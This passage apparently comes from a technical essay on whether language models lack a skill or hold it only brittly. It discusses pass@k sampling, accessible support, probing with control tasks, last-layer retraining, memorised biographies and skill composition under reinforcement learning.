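A more basic problem with a definition based on unlimited attempts is that every model would have every skill that can be shown in a finite text, so training could never add another such skill. A language model gives every possible next token some probability, however small, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any finite text, including a correct proof of any theorem that has one.

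Yue and colleagues concede that even choosing tokens uniformly at random would succeed if k were astronomically large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a particular ten-token answer would take about 10⁴⁷ attempts on average. They reply that their base models succeeded within 128 to 1,024 attempts. This is a sensible defence of their experiment, but it replaces unlimited sampling with a limit on the number of attempts.

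Ordinary sampling settings avoid the problem, but arbitrarily. Yue and colleagues, for instance, kept only the most likely tokens at each step, up to a total probability of 95%, which makes some texts impossible. Raising the cutoff to 99% could then give the model new "skills" without changing its weights. Harding and Sharadin's analysis excludes such accidental successes by requiring reliability. A definition that allows rare successes needs another limit, and the obvious one is how much effort someone is willing to make.

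### Accessible support

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose such a limit. In mathematics, the support of a distribution is the set of outcomes with a probability above zero. Li and Liu define accessible support as the set of behaviours that a model can practically produce within finite budgets for things like sampling and search. Elicitation is training that makes behaviours in this set more reliable, and capability creation is training that adds new behaviours to it.

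They start from a standard result about RL that penalises a model for moving away from its base version. If p₀(y) is the base model's probability of producing response y, R(y) is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty, the best trained distribution is:

q(y) ∝ p₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

Suppose right answers get a reward of 1, wrong ones get 0, and β is 0.1. If right answers together had a probability of 0.01% before training, the formula raises it to about 69%. Reweighting alone can therefore produce a large improvement, although a response with zero probability would stay at zero. The formula describes the best possible outcome, which training may not reach. With eight attempts at a time, for example, fewer than one batch in 1,000 would at first contain a right answer to reinforce.

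Li and Liu distinguish four situations. In the first, the model already produces the behaviour regularly. In the second, it produces the behaviour so rarely that only repeated sampling reveals it. Training elicits the behaviour in both of these cases. In the third, the behaviour lies behind a "barrier", a series of unlikely steps that ordinary sampling seldom completes. In the fourth, the model cannot produce the behaviour until it gets new information or tools.

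Barriers make the word "creation" questionable. If a solution has ten steps and the model gets each right half the time, it completes the solution about once in 1,024 attempts. A program that checked every step and repeated only the failures would need about 20 step attempts on average. Training on solutions found this way could make the model reliable at the whole task, and Li and Liu would class that as closer to creation than to elicitation, even though the model could already do every step before training.

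Li and Liu's proposal solves the problem of unlimited sampling, because a proof that would take 10⁴⁷ attempts is plainly inaccessible. But it doesn't settle whether training added a skill, because the answer depends on how many attempts are allowed. Suppose RL raises a success rate from 0.1% to 50%. The base model had a 6% chance of succeeding within 64 attempts, so by that standard RL appears to have created the capability. If 10,000 attempts are allowed, the base model would almost certainly have succeeded, and RL appears only to have elicited the capability. Li and Liu accept that there is no single way to estimate accessible support, and that it depends on the model, the sampling method, the way of judging answers and the compute budget.

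That makes it a useful rule for reporting results rather than a test for a skill. Someone who claims that RL created a capability should state how many attempts the base model had when it failed, and preferably publish the whole pass@k curve. The right number of attempts depends on the purpose. A safety test should allow as many as an attacker could make, while a developer planning RL should use the number that training will make, since that determines whether there will be any successes to reinforce.

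### Reading the results for missing and brittle skills

Repeated success is good evidence that a skill isn't wholly missing if the answers are hard to guess, as with programs that must pass many tests. Multiple-choice questions are unsuitable because a model can easily guess right. If a blind guess is right with probability g, the tester should compare the model's score over k attempts with 1 − (1 − g)ᵏ, the chance that at least one of k guesses is right. This baseline is too low when a model can rule out some answers without solving the problem. Testers can guard better against lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind the successes, or by changing the numbers in the problem and testing again.

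*Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping k between 2 and 32, so that flawed reasoning is less likely to reach the right answer by luck. But this also hides rare skills, since a model with a 2% success rate has only a 48% chance of succeeding within 32 attempts. For diagnosis, it makes more sense to keep k large and check how the model reached its answers.

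To look for brittleness, a tester can compare pass@k on ordinary and altered inputs. Suppose a model gets 95% of sums right on the first attempt, but only 3% when the numbers have extra leading zeros. If it solves nearly all the altered sums within 128 attempts, as expected from a steady 3% success rate, its skill is brittle, because it can still add in the new layout but does so unreliably.

If every attempt fails, the skill could be either missing or brittle. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) treats consistent failure over a very large number of samples as a sign that a problem lies beyond a model's reasoning boundary. That may be true of the problem as posed, but a model with a brittle skill can also fail every time. The addition model that dropped a digit from each four-digit number was following a rule that gives wrong answers at that length, so it might make the same mistake on every attempt.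 Repeated sampling varies only the model's random choices, so the tester should also vary the wording and layout of the input.

A skill that appears only under repeated sampling is useful only if someone can recognise the right answer. Chen and colleagues trained a version of Codex further, and it solved 37.7% of problems with one attempt. When the model made 100 attempts at each problem and they used the tests to pick a working program, it solved 77.5%. When they instead picked the program to which the model gave the highest average probability per token, without running the tests, it solved 44.5%.

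## Knowledge stored in the network but not used

Repeated sampling can miss information that a network stores but never uses. In the example of cows and camels, running the network a thousand times on one picture would not have revealed that it had encoded the animal's shape, because the background always outweighed the shape.

Knowledge is stored but unused when the network contains the information a task needs but its answer doesn't depend on that information. A missing skill usually calls for new training data, but with stored knowledge the developer may only need to change how the network uses what it already has. If the network uses the information for some inputs but not others, the skill is brittle. Brittleness has other causes too. For example, nothing suggests that the addition model that dropped a digit from longer numbers had stored the right rule.

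### Reading a network's activity with a probe

As a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, known as its activity. A probe is a small classifier that tries to read a particular piece of information from those numbers. To find out whether a language model registers parts of speech, for example, a researcher would:

1. Collect sentences in which people have labelled each word as a noun, a verb and so on.
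2. Run the sentences through the model without changing its weights, and record one layer's activity for each word.
3. Train the probe to predict the labels from the recorded activity.
4. Test the probe on new sentences.

The simplest probe is a linear probe, which computes Ah + b from the recorded activity h and picks the label with the highest score. Training adjusts A and b. Other probes are small neural networks.

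The standard objection is that the probe may have learned the task itself. If the activity reveals which word the model is reading, a probe can memorise that "dog" is a noun, even if the model registers nothing about nouns. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. The model can't have learned these labels, so the probe has to memorise them. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

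selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

A linear probe on ELMo, a language model from 2018, got 97.2% of the real labels right and 71.2% of the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer got 97.3% of the real labels right, but also 92.8% of the random ones, so its high score is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Even when an untrained network replaced ELMo's upper layers, a linear probe got 96.3% of the real labels right.

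Random labels are an imperfect control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but has only one label in the control, which may make the control task relatively easy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels fell substantially when the probe read a network with random weights, so the control score depends on the network as well as the probe. Low selectivity also doesn't prove that the information is absent. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), low selectivity leaves open whether the probe relied on irrelevant features.

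Researchers now adapt the control to whatever clue a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to separate internal states that lead to success from those that lead to failure. A state's position in the text already helps predict success, so the control shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 real probes in the main analysis scored higher than their controls, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. On this measure, guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

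Even a selective probe shows only that information is present. To find out whether the network uses it, a researcher has to change the activity and check whether the answer changes. In activation patching, the researcher runs the network on two related prompts, such as 23 + 34 and 24 + 34, and copies part of the activity from the second run into the first. If the answer changes from 57 to 58, that activity affects the answer. If a probe can detect the changed digit there but the answer stays at 57, the network does not use the information at that point.

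Removing one pattern of activity without changing the answer doesn't prove that the network can do without the information, because it may still use a copy elsewhere. *Refit the Probe* (2026) states in its subtitle that "single-direction ablation is not a necessity test."

### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of an image classifier combines the features from earlier layers into a score for each label. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested whether networks that rely on backgrounds have still learned useful features of the objects. They trained a network on Waterbirds, a set of artificial pictures in which waterbirds usually appear over water and landbirds over land. Only 240 of the 4,795 training pictures (5%) broke this pattern.

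The researchers then kept the earlier layers unchanged and replaced the last layer with a new one, trained on a small, separate set of pictures with every combination of bird and background equally common. They did the same with photographs of faces, where a network used gender to predict hair colour, and with two language tasks. The table gives accuracy on the worst group (the combination with the lowest accuracy) and average accuracy, weighted by how common each group was in training.

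| Task | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| Hair colour | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Sentence pairs | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| Toxic comments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The new last layer is itself a linear probe, so it might have learned to recognise birds from the balanced pictures. A related experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues rules this out as the whole explanation. They trained a network on pictures in which the background always matched the bird, and it got only 38.4% of its worst group right on ordinary test pictures. When they put the same birds on a plain grey background, the unchanged network got 94% right, almost as many as a network trained only on pictures with grey backgrounds. It could already recognise the birds but relied on the background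 whenever there was one, so its skill was brittle.

All these bird networks had first been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and may have learned some of the bird features there. The researchers therefore also trained networks from scratch on two-part images. The top half showed a 0 or a 1, and the bottom half showed one of two things that are harder to tell apart, such as a coat or a dress. The bottom half determined the right answer, but in training the digit almost always corresponded to the same answer.

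When the digit agreed in every training picture, the networks got 0% of the conflicting pictures right. A new last layer still recovered high accuracy for coats and dresses, and for handwritten sevens and nines. For cars and trucks, which are harder to tell apart, it did so only if at least 1% of the training pictures had broken the pattern. With a perfect clue available, the network seems to have learned too little about cars and trucks for a new last layer to use. That failure is closer to a missing skill, although the training pictures contained all the necessary information.

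Later work supports the main result but shows its limits. According to Kirichenko and colleagues, Izmailov and others found that ordinary training produces features highly competitive with those from methods designed to avoid shortcuts. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) repeated the procedure on skin-lesion images in which a patch beside the lesion was a misleading clue. Accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but accuracy on harmless lesions without a patch fell significantly. The paper questions whether retraining removes every unwanted feature from the network's decisions.

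Some reliance on the wrong feature comes from layers before the last one. When an object's shape and surface texture suggest different answers, a standard ImageNet network follows the shape only 21.4% of the time. Retraining only the last layer on pictures without their original textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on such pictures gave 81.4%.

### Facts memorised in one wording

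Language models can also store facts in a form they can't retrieve when asked ordinary questions. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. They wrote one six-sentence biography per person and trained small transformers from scratch on these texts. They fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. The original training had included everyone's biography, so the models had already read every answer.

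The models memorised the biographies almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each fact with over 99% accuracy. After fine-tuning, they also correctly answered nearly all the questions they had practised. But one model correctly answered only 9.7% of the questions about people who did not appear in the practice questions. The researchers then varied the original training text.

| Original training text | Correct answers about the other people |
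|---|---|
| One biography each | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, sentences in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, sentences shuffled five ways | 70% |
| Five wordings, sentences shuffled | 96.6% |
| One biography each, mixed with questions about half the people | 86.6% |

To explain the failure, Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes on the models' activity at several points in a biography. In the model trained on one biography per person, a probe placed before the facts that preceded the employer predicted the employer only about 2% of the time. Accuracy rose to almost 100% at the word just before the employer's name. The model had apparently linked the employer to the preceding facts, as in "someone with this birth date and this university works for Meta". A question includes only the person's name, so the model doesn't have those facts to work from. Birth dates came straight after the name in every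 biography, and the model answered 33% of the questions about them correctly.

With five wordings and shuffled sentences, the probes recovered all six facts almost perfectly as soon as the name had appeared. The contrast also answers much of the usual objection to probes, that they may learn the facts themselves. Such a probe should have succeeded with both models, because the people, facts and probing method were the same.

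The single-biography model can state someone's employer when it continues the original text but not when it answers a question, so this skill is brittle. After fine-tuning on 300,000 questions about half the people, the model still scored low on questions about the other half, so someone relying on this inoculation test alone could easily have concluded that the knowledge was missing. The failure persisted in a model with 682 million weights that had been trained on every biography 1,350 times. The better remedy for a developer is to rewrite the original text in several ways or to include questions in the training data from the start.

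Allen-Zhu and Li also found that varied biographies of some people, whom they call celebrities, improved answers about others who had only one biography. In notes added later, they report similar results from their follow-up with 20 million people and models of up to a billion weights. They also say that Jiang and colleagues confirmed the findings on Llama-7B, a model trained on ordinary text. The effect of varied wording may partly explain why models do badly on rare facts, since a fact in only a few documents probably appears in only a few wordings.

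### Knowing a rule and applying it

Testers who lack access to a model's internals can keep the required knowledge the same and make it harder to apply. *KLEAR* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) does this with Korean exam questions. Suppose a question depends on the rule that customers may return goods within 14 days. An easy version makes the link between the rule and the case explicit. A harder version describes the purchase and leaves the model to work out whether the rule applies. The hardest version adds a competing rule, such as an exception for custom-made goods, so the model must decide which rule applies.

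For each source question, a language model listed the facts and rules needed to answer it, then wrote harder questions that used only that list. Automated checks and human annotators removed faulty questions, leaving 287. Of the candidate questions written without a list, 20.4% required outside knowledge, compared with 1.9% of those written with one.

Thirty source questions had versions at all three difficulty levels. GPT-5.4 read the reasoning behind three Korean models' wrong answers and classified the main cause of each error. In a knowledge failure, the model recalled a fact wrongly or never mentioned the required rule. In an application failure, it mentioned the right knowledge but misapplied it. From the easiest level to the hardest, application failures rose from 37.3% of errors to 60.0% and then 76.9%, while knowledge failures fell from 41.8% to 14.3%.

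The fall in knowledge failures is suspicious, because a model that lacks a fact should lack it at every level. The researchers chose source questions that at least two of the three models got wrong, so knowledge failures made up at least 28% of all answers at the easiest level. At the hardest level, they made up only about 10%. This may be because a new question can depend on a different item from the same list, one that the model knows. GPT-5.4 may also have misclassified some errors.

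Supplying the knowledge gives better evidence. When Kim, Kang and colleagues put facts from the list into the prompts of eight models, the models answered between 62.7% and 94.3% of the hardest questions correctly. Explaining how the facts relate added between 2.9 and 15.3 percentage points. The weakness varies widely between models. Without any help, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol got 92.3% of the hardest questions right and the Korean model Solar Open got 28.2%.

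In *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (January 2026), Feng, Chen and colleagues broke 1,500 problems into the individual facts needed to solve them. They asked smaller and older models about each fact ten times, then added the facts a model didn't know to its prompt for the full problem. On programming problems, the reasoning of OpenAI's o4-mini covered every required fact in 77.0% of cases, but it both covered them all and produced a working program in only 40.6%. So o4-mini failed almost half the time even when its reasoning included all the facts. Some of those programs may have failed because of ordinary coding errors or other problems unrelated to the facts.

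Supplying facts helped much more on questions that required following a chain of facts from Wikipedia. The share of these questions that Qwen-3 1.7B answered correctly, with all the facts in its reasoning, rose from 4.5% to 83.6%, so missing information had caused most of its failures there. But the model used the supplied facts much less reliably when the prompt also contained the missing facts for hundreds of other questions, and its score fell to 22.2%.

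### Tracing real failures inside the network

Most internal studies use artificial tasks or short prompts. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, tried to trace failures on four widely used benchmarks in models with fewer than 8 billion weights. They looked for the first token at which an answer went wrong and for an alternative token that would have put the model back on course. They then calculated:

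Δℓ = ℓ(wrong token) − ℓ(right token)

The score ℓ determines how likely the model is to choose a token. When the wrong token's score is 1 higher than the right token's (Δℓ = 1), the model is about 2.7 times as likely to choose the wrong token. The researchers worked backwards through the layers to estimate how much each word of the input had contributed to Δℓ.

In one case, Qwen3-0.6B wrote a comma even though the prompt forbade commas. The word "commas" in the instruction had not made a comma less likely, whereas in the larger Qwen3-4B it clearly had. Giving too little weight to relevant words was the most common pattern in the failures that the researchers could explain. This fault is similar to making too little use of stored knowledge, except that the information was in the prompt rather than in the weights.

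In one direct test of the estimates, hiding the most influential input tokens, about two on average, was enough to stop the model from making its error. This shows that the method can find words that cause a mistake, although avoiding one wrong token doesn't guarantee a right answer.

The method covers only a minority of failures. Of 926 failures, about 196 had a single wrong token and a replacement that met the researchers' criteria. The share ranged from 17% on long tasks for AI agents to 41% in mathematics. Many of the mathematical errors in this group remained unexplained. For example, Qwen3-0.6B had correctly begun the value of 1.0175²⁰ as 1.4 but gave 0 a higher probability than 1 as the next digit. Tan and colleagues think explaining such a mistake may require following the calculation through individual neurons.

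Their method also can't yet handle failures that build up over several steps, where no single token is at fault. Activation patching needs two closely matched prompts, which are often hard to construct for a real failure. Both methods require access to the network's internals, so outsiders can't use them on commercial models whose weights are secret.

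## New combinations of known skills

A model can also fail at a task when it can do each part but can't combine the parts. Suppose it can convert the base-16 number 1F to 31 and can double 31, but gives a wrong answer when asked to double the decimal value of 1F. Its training never included the two steps together. Failures of composition, the use of several skills together in one task, are the hardest to classify, because there are good arguments for calling them missing skills and for calling them brittleness.

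### Two arguments about the same failure

One can argue that the combined skill is missing:

1. Problems of the form f(g(x)) are a class of tasks with a rule of their own.
2. Solving them takes something that neither f nor g includes. The model has to work out the order, keep the result of g and pass it to f.
3. Training contained no examples of this, and the model fails under all test conditions.
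4. A skill that a model lacks under all test conditions, because training did not supply it, is missing.

One can also argue that the parts are brittle:

1. The rule for f applies to every valid input, wherever the input comes from.
2. The result of g is a valid input for f.
3. The model does f reliably when a tester types in the input.
4. Solving f(g(x)) takes nothing except doing g and then f, so a failure means that one of them works on some inputs but not on others that its rule covers.

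Combining two known skills may require an additional skill, which could be general or specific to each combination. With 25 functions, there are 625 ordered pairs and 15,625 triples, so teaching each one separately would be impractical. If training on some pairs also fixes the model's failures on the others, the model lacked one general skill of combining rather than hundreds of specific ones.

A tester can check the parts by supplying the value of g(x) and asking the model only to apply f. If the model still fails, f is brittle on the inputs that g produces. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) extends this check to longer solutions. Let H(t) be the chance that the model finishes correctly after receiving the first t steps of a correct solution. A large value of H(t) − H(0) suggests that the model has trouble assembling the steps by itself. Some difference is normal because the model has fewer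 steps left to get wrong. If f and g each succeed 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the model should solve 81% of the combined problems, and supplying g(x) should raise this to 90%. Only a combined score well below 81% needs another explanation.

Skills that look reliable alone may fail in a sequence because the sequence gives them unfamiliar inputs. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) call this coverage shift. They used RL to train a model with 4 billion weights either on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, or on sequences of insertions and deletions. Training on single operations improved performance on sequences little or not at all, while training on sequences improved performance on both. Sequences teach a model to combine operations and also expose each operation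 to a wider range of inputs, so either could explain the result.

### The SCAN test

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni's *Generalization without systematicity* (2017) introduced SCAN, a well-known test of composition that pairs simple commands with sequences of actions. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), networks were almost perfect when the researchers split the commands at random between training and testing, but did very poorly when the test required longer sequences of actions than those in training, or when a word had appeared in training only on its own. For example, a network might learn "walk", "walk twice" and "jump" but fail at "jump twice". A person who learns an invented verb such as "dax" can understand "dax twice" immediately.

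These networks may have learned a rule that fits the data. Every training example with "jump" consisted of that word alone, so none showed that "jump" combines with other words as "walk" does. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) attributes the failure to such regularities in the training set. An early reply to Lake and Baroni, *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), argues that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation.

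### Learning to combine

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) test f(g(x)) more directly in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They invented 25 functions that transform strings of letters and gave them meaningless names, such as func_16, so that a model couldn't guess what they did. They taught Llama-3.1-8B all of the functions one at a time, then trained it with RL on either single functions or pairs. The RL prompts gave the functions' names but not their definitions, and the reward was based on whether the final answer was right. They then tested the model on functions that had not appeared in the RL stage.

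After RL on single functions, the model applied about 90% of single functions correctly but solved fewer than 25% of pairs and almost none of the longer chains. If its errors on each function were independent, it would have solved about 81% of pairs, so accumulated errors on single functions can't explain the result. RL on pairs raised accuracy on chains of three from 5% to about 30%, and on chains of four from 1% to 15%. Because the RL stage included neither these functions nor these chain lengths, the model seems to have learned something general about combining functions.

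The training method also mattered. In rejection fine-tuning, a model trains on its own correct solutions. With the same pairs, this method reached only 15% on new pairs and never more than 2.6% on chains of three, compared with 64% and 27% for RL. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* offers an explanation from a different task, where rejection fine-tuning produced many shortcuts, often invalid, while RL concentrated on valid procedures that the model could reuse.

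Yuan and colleagues also found that the skill carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. RL on strings raised accuracy on the three-level puzzles to 35%, provided the model had already learned the basic steps of Countdown. This supports the view that the model had lacked a general ability to combine skills.

Early in training, the model often ignored one of the functions or misunderstood how they fitted together. After RL on pairs, 55% of its remaining failures came from applying a single function wrongly. A low score on a long chain could therefore reflect a missing skill at first and brittle component skills later.

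These results also help explain failures in mathematics. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained with RL on separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on those skills, but almost always failed to generalise to problems that needed two of them together. Yuan and colleagues point out that this training gave the models no incentive to combine skills.

The difficulty of a new combination depends on its structure as well as its number of steps. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) represents Countdown solutions as trees in which each branch is a smaller calculation. RL helped models solve larger puzzles and produce new tree shapes, but they mastered shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones. Their performance on trees that leaned to the right remained fragile, even compared with other trees of the same depth.

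### When there is nothing to reinforce

RL sometimes fails to teach a model to combine skills, even when the model performs each one perfectly. Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, going back to 0 after 9. The test problems required two to four operations, including both F and G. The table shows first-attempt accuracy before and after RL, averaged over three runs.

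| Training before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, plus 100 combinations | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| F and G, plus 300 combinations | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |
| F only, plus 300 combinations | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |

After training on F and G separately, all three models did both almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 combined problems in 64 attempts each. After RL, two of them still solved none. Qu later found in the training logs that the third, Gemma, could occasionally solve 6 of the 2,000 problems used for RL. Gemma improved because RL could reinforce those few successes.

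Qu distinguishes three situations. If a model has the component skills and sometimes produces whole solutions, RL can make those solutions more common. If it has the skills but almost never produces a whole solution, it is "composition-limited" and needs examples of combining them. If it lacks some of the skills, it is "acquisition-limited" and may need to learn them first. A result in *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) fits this account. On chains of four string functions, supervised practice in combining functions brought accuracy to about 40%, and further RL raised it to about 50%. RL without that practice stayed below 3%, even with twice as many tokens.

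The results of Qu and of Yuan and colleagues therefore seem to disagree mostly because their models had different abilities at the start. The Llama model already solved some combinations before RL on pairs, while two of Qu's models solved none. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) is consistent with this. The researchers taught a small model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards, backwards or with a mixture of both. After RL, the model taught both strategies had learned which one suited each puzzle and solved at least 95% of the puzzles. Models taught one strategy levelled off at about 50% to 60%, and the researchers saw no new strategy emerge.

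There is more disagreement about how well the component skills need to work. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested a model on questions that combine a memorised fact with one in the prompt. For example, the prompt might name a newspaper's new chief editor, and the model has to remember who her business partner is and what he does. They fine-tuned the model, which has 1.5 billion weights, either on the two skills separately or directly on combined questions.

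| Fine-tuned on | Familiar combinations | New combinations | Combinations with a relation absent from the practice questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two skills separately | 35.2% | 28.2% | 24.1% |
| Combined questions | 90.3% | 76.3% | 18.4% |

Training directly on combined questions gave much better results on familiar combinations than training on the separate skills, but slightly worse results when a relation was new. RL on combined questions then greatly improved the model trained on separate skills but hardly improved the one trained directly on combinations. In further comparisons, only models that had learned both skills generalised well at every level. Cheng and colleagues conclude that mastering both skills is a strict prerequisite.

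Qu's last row is evidence against such a strict rule. In both the Qwen and Gemma families, those models never practised G alone and got almost every problem that tested G alone wrong. But after seeing 300 combinations, they could use G inside some complete solutions, and RL made them better at it. Testing the parts separately can therefore miss a skill that works only in combination. Qu accepts that the experiments do not yet show that measuring the parts improves predictions over counting complete solutions alone.

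### How much earlier exposure is enough

All these models except the smallest experimental ones had been trained on large amounts of text that the researchers couldn't inspect. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, three researchers at Carnegie Mellon University avoided this problem by controlling every stage of training. They pre-trained models with 100 million weights on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems, each requiring 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. A program created each problem by generating a network of quantities that depend on one another and expressing it as a story, such as one about animals in a zoo. An answer counted as correct only if every step leading to it was also correct.

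The researchers then applied RL with 200,000 samples from one of four ranges: 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations. On test problems within the pre-training range, RL improved first attempts but never pass@128, the chance of at least one success in 128 attempts. On problems with 11 to 20 operations, pass@128 rose, and RL on 11 to 14 operations raised it every time, by up to 42%. The base model could solve some problems with 11 to 14 operations but almost never solved one with 15 or more, so RL on those longer problems had few correct solutions to reinforce.

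This result helps to reconcile the findings of Yuan and colleagues with those of Yue and colleagues, who found little gain when models were allowed many attempts at mathematics that pre-training had covered heavily. But longer problems are not necessarily new combinations in a strong sense. Cheng and colleagues criticise treating longer chains of the same few operations as evidence of a new skill. A model that manages ten operations but fails at twelve resembles one that can add three-digit numbers but not six-digit ones, so improvement on longer chains may be the repair of a brittle skill.

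A second experiment varied the story setting of the problems instead of their length. Pre-training contained problems of 2 to 20 operations in one setting, and only the simplest two-operation problems in another. RL then used both settings equally, with problems of up to 20 operations. When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of pre-training, the skill did not transfer to that setting after RL. At 1%, RL succeeded even on the hardest problems, with gains in pass@128 of up to 60%. On problems of 11 to 20 operations, the correct solutions also followed more new structures, so the models were not just copying solutions from the first setting.

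The 1% figure is not a general threshold. The models failed at 0.1%, and the researchers tested nothing between 0.1% and 1%, so the change could occur anywhere in that range. The experiment also can't show whether the share or the absolute number matters. If the percentages refer to tokens, 1% is 100 million tokens in this pre-training set but would be 100 billion in a set of ten trillion. These models were also trained only on word problems. A model trained on ordinary text would already know about zoos and schools, and might need far fewer examples to connect them with arithmetic.

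The developer can also add a stage of supervised training between pre-training and RL. Adding this stage, with problems of 11 to 14 operations, improved results on the hardest problems by 10.8% over RL alone for the same total computation. Rewarding correct steps as well as correct answers raised first-attempt accuracy by another 4% to 5% on problems of 15 to 20 operations.

### The Mirage experiments

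Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, draw a more pessimistic conclusion from similarly controlled experiments. They propose that written reasoning works when a problem resembles the training data and breaks down as the difference grows. They report that reasoning becomes fragile under even moderate changes in the task, the length of the text or the reasoning, or the format of the question.

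The task experiments used two operations on short strings. One moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR, and the other moves the first letter to the end, giving PPLEA. Models got 100% of familiar combinations exactly right. When training included every pair except the second operation applied twice, they got 0.01% of the examples of that pair right. Their intermediate steps were correct every time, but their final answers were almost always wrong.

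In a result that was almost the reverse, models trained on one order of the two operations and tested on the other wrote the wrong steps but gave the right answer every time, because these operations produce the same string in either order. The models would score 100% on final answers alone but 0% if their reasoning also had to be correct. Zhao and colleagues see both results as evidence that the models were reproducing familiar patterns.

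Two basic operations make only four possible pairs, and the models in the main test had seen three of them. They could learn these as three separate procedures without learning the reusable parts they share. Yuan and colleagues used 25 functions, which made a general method much more useful for their model to learn. Adding a 0.015% share of unfamiliar examples also let Zhao and colleagues' models generalise quickly. As with other inoculation tests, this result doesn't show whether the examples taught the models a new skill or extended one they already had.

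Zhao and colleagues support their account with a bound on the error a model makes in use:

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + B√(ln(1/δ)/2n)

Here B is the largest possible loss on one example, n is the number of training examples, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The shift Δ runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no cases in common. When Δ is small, the bound guarantees that the error won't rise much. But once Δ reaches 0.5, the middle term alone equals B, so the bound allows any error, including zero, and we can't use it to predict that a model will fail on unfamiliar cases. Papazov and colleagues' controller, for example, learned from three-digit sums and correctly added 5,000-digit numbers, even though the training and test sums had no lengths in common.

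Critics also object that these models are far from frontier systems. Those that Zhao and colleagues trained from scratch had between 62,000 and 3 billion weights and were trained only on strings of letters. The researchers found the same pattern in Llama3-8B and Qwen3-14B, so it is not confined to tiny models, but these are still small compared with the leading systems. The range of training probably matters more than the number of weights. A leading model has been trained on a great many instructions to do one thing and then another, so an unfamiliar pair of operations may still be a familiar kind of task. The experiments show that a narrow training set can produce very brittle reasoning, but they do not show that reasoning in leading models is a mirage.

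### What counts as inside the training distribution

Some people extend such findings to all language models, claiming that they succeed only inside their training distribution. Tom Cunningham set out a version of this view in April 2026 in *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs*, an essay that is still partly a draft. He proposes that a language model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contain "sufficiently similar tasks". A task's rarity should therefore predict a model's success better than it predicts a person's. His example is "chmess", or chess with slightly altered rules. A good human chess player will typically be only somewhat worse at chmess, but Cunningham expects a language model to be far worse.

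Cunningham's account allows for new combinations of known skills. A request to multiply 132 by 832 and name the capital of Bolivia is rare, but a model can split it into two common tasks. This example is easier than f(g(x)), however, because neither answer depends on the other. Qu's models performed each operation perfectly on its own but failed when one had to be applied to the result of the other. To cover that case, the account must also require similar training examples for combining skills.

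The lookup-table account could also explain why models do worse on tasks that take people longer, since a long task is more likely to contain a rare part. But accumulated errors would produce the same pattern without any rare parts. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a chain of 100 independent steps about 37% of the time. The correlation between length and failure is therefore weak evidence for the account.

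Taken literally, the claim that similar training data are enough for success is false. Allen-Zhu and Li's single-biography model had memorised every fact in the test but still got most of the answers wrong. Cunningham could reply that biographies are not sufficiently similar to questions. That reply is reasonable, but it leads to the main objection, that the account explains nothing unless it predicts failures. If people judge similarity after seeing the result, they can choose whichever judgement fits the account.

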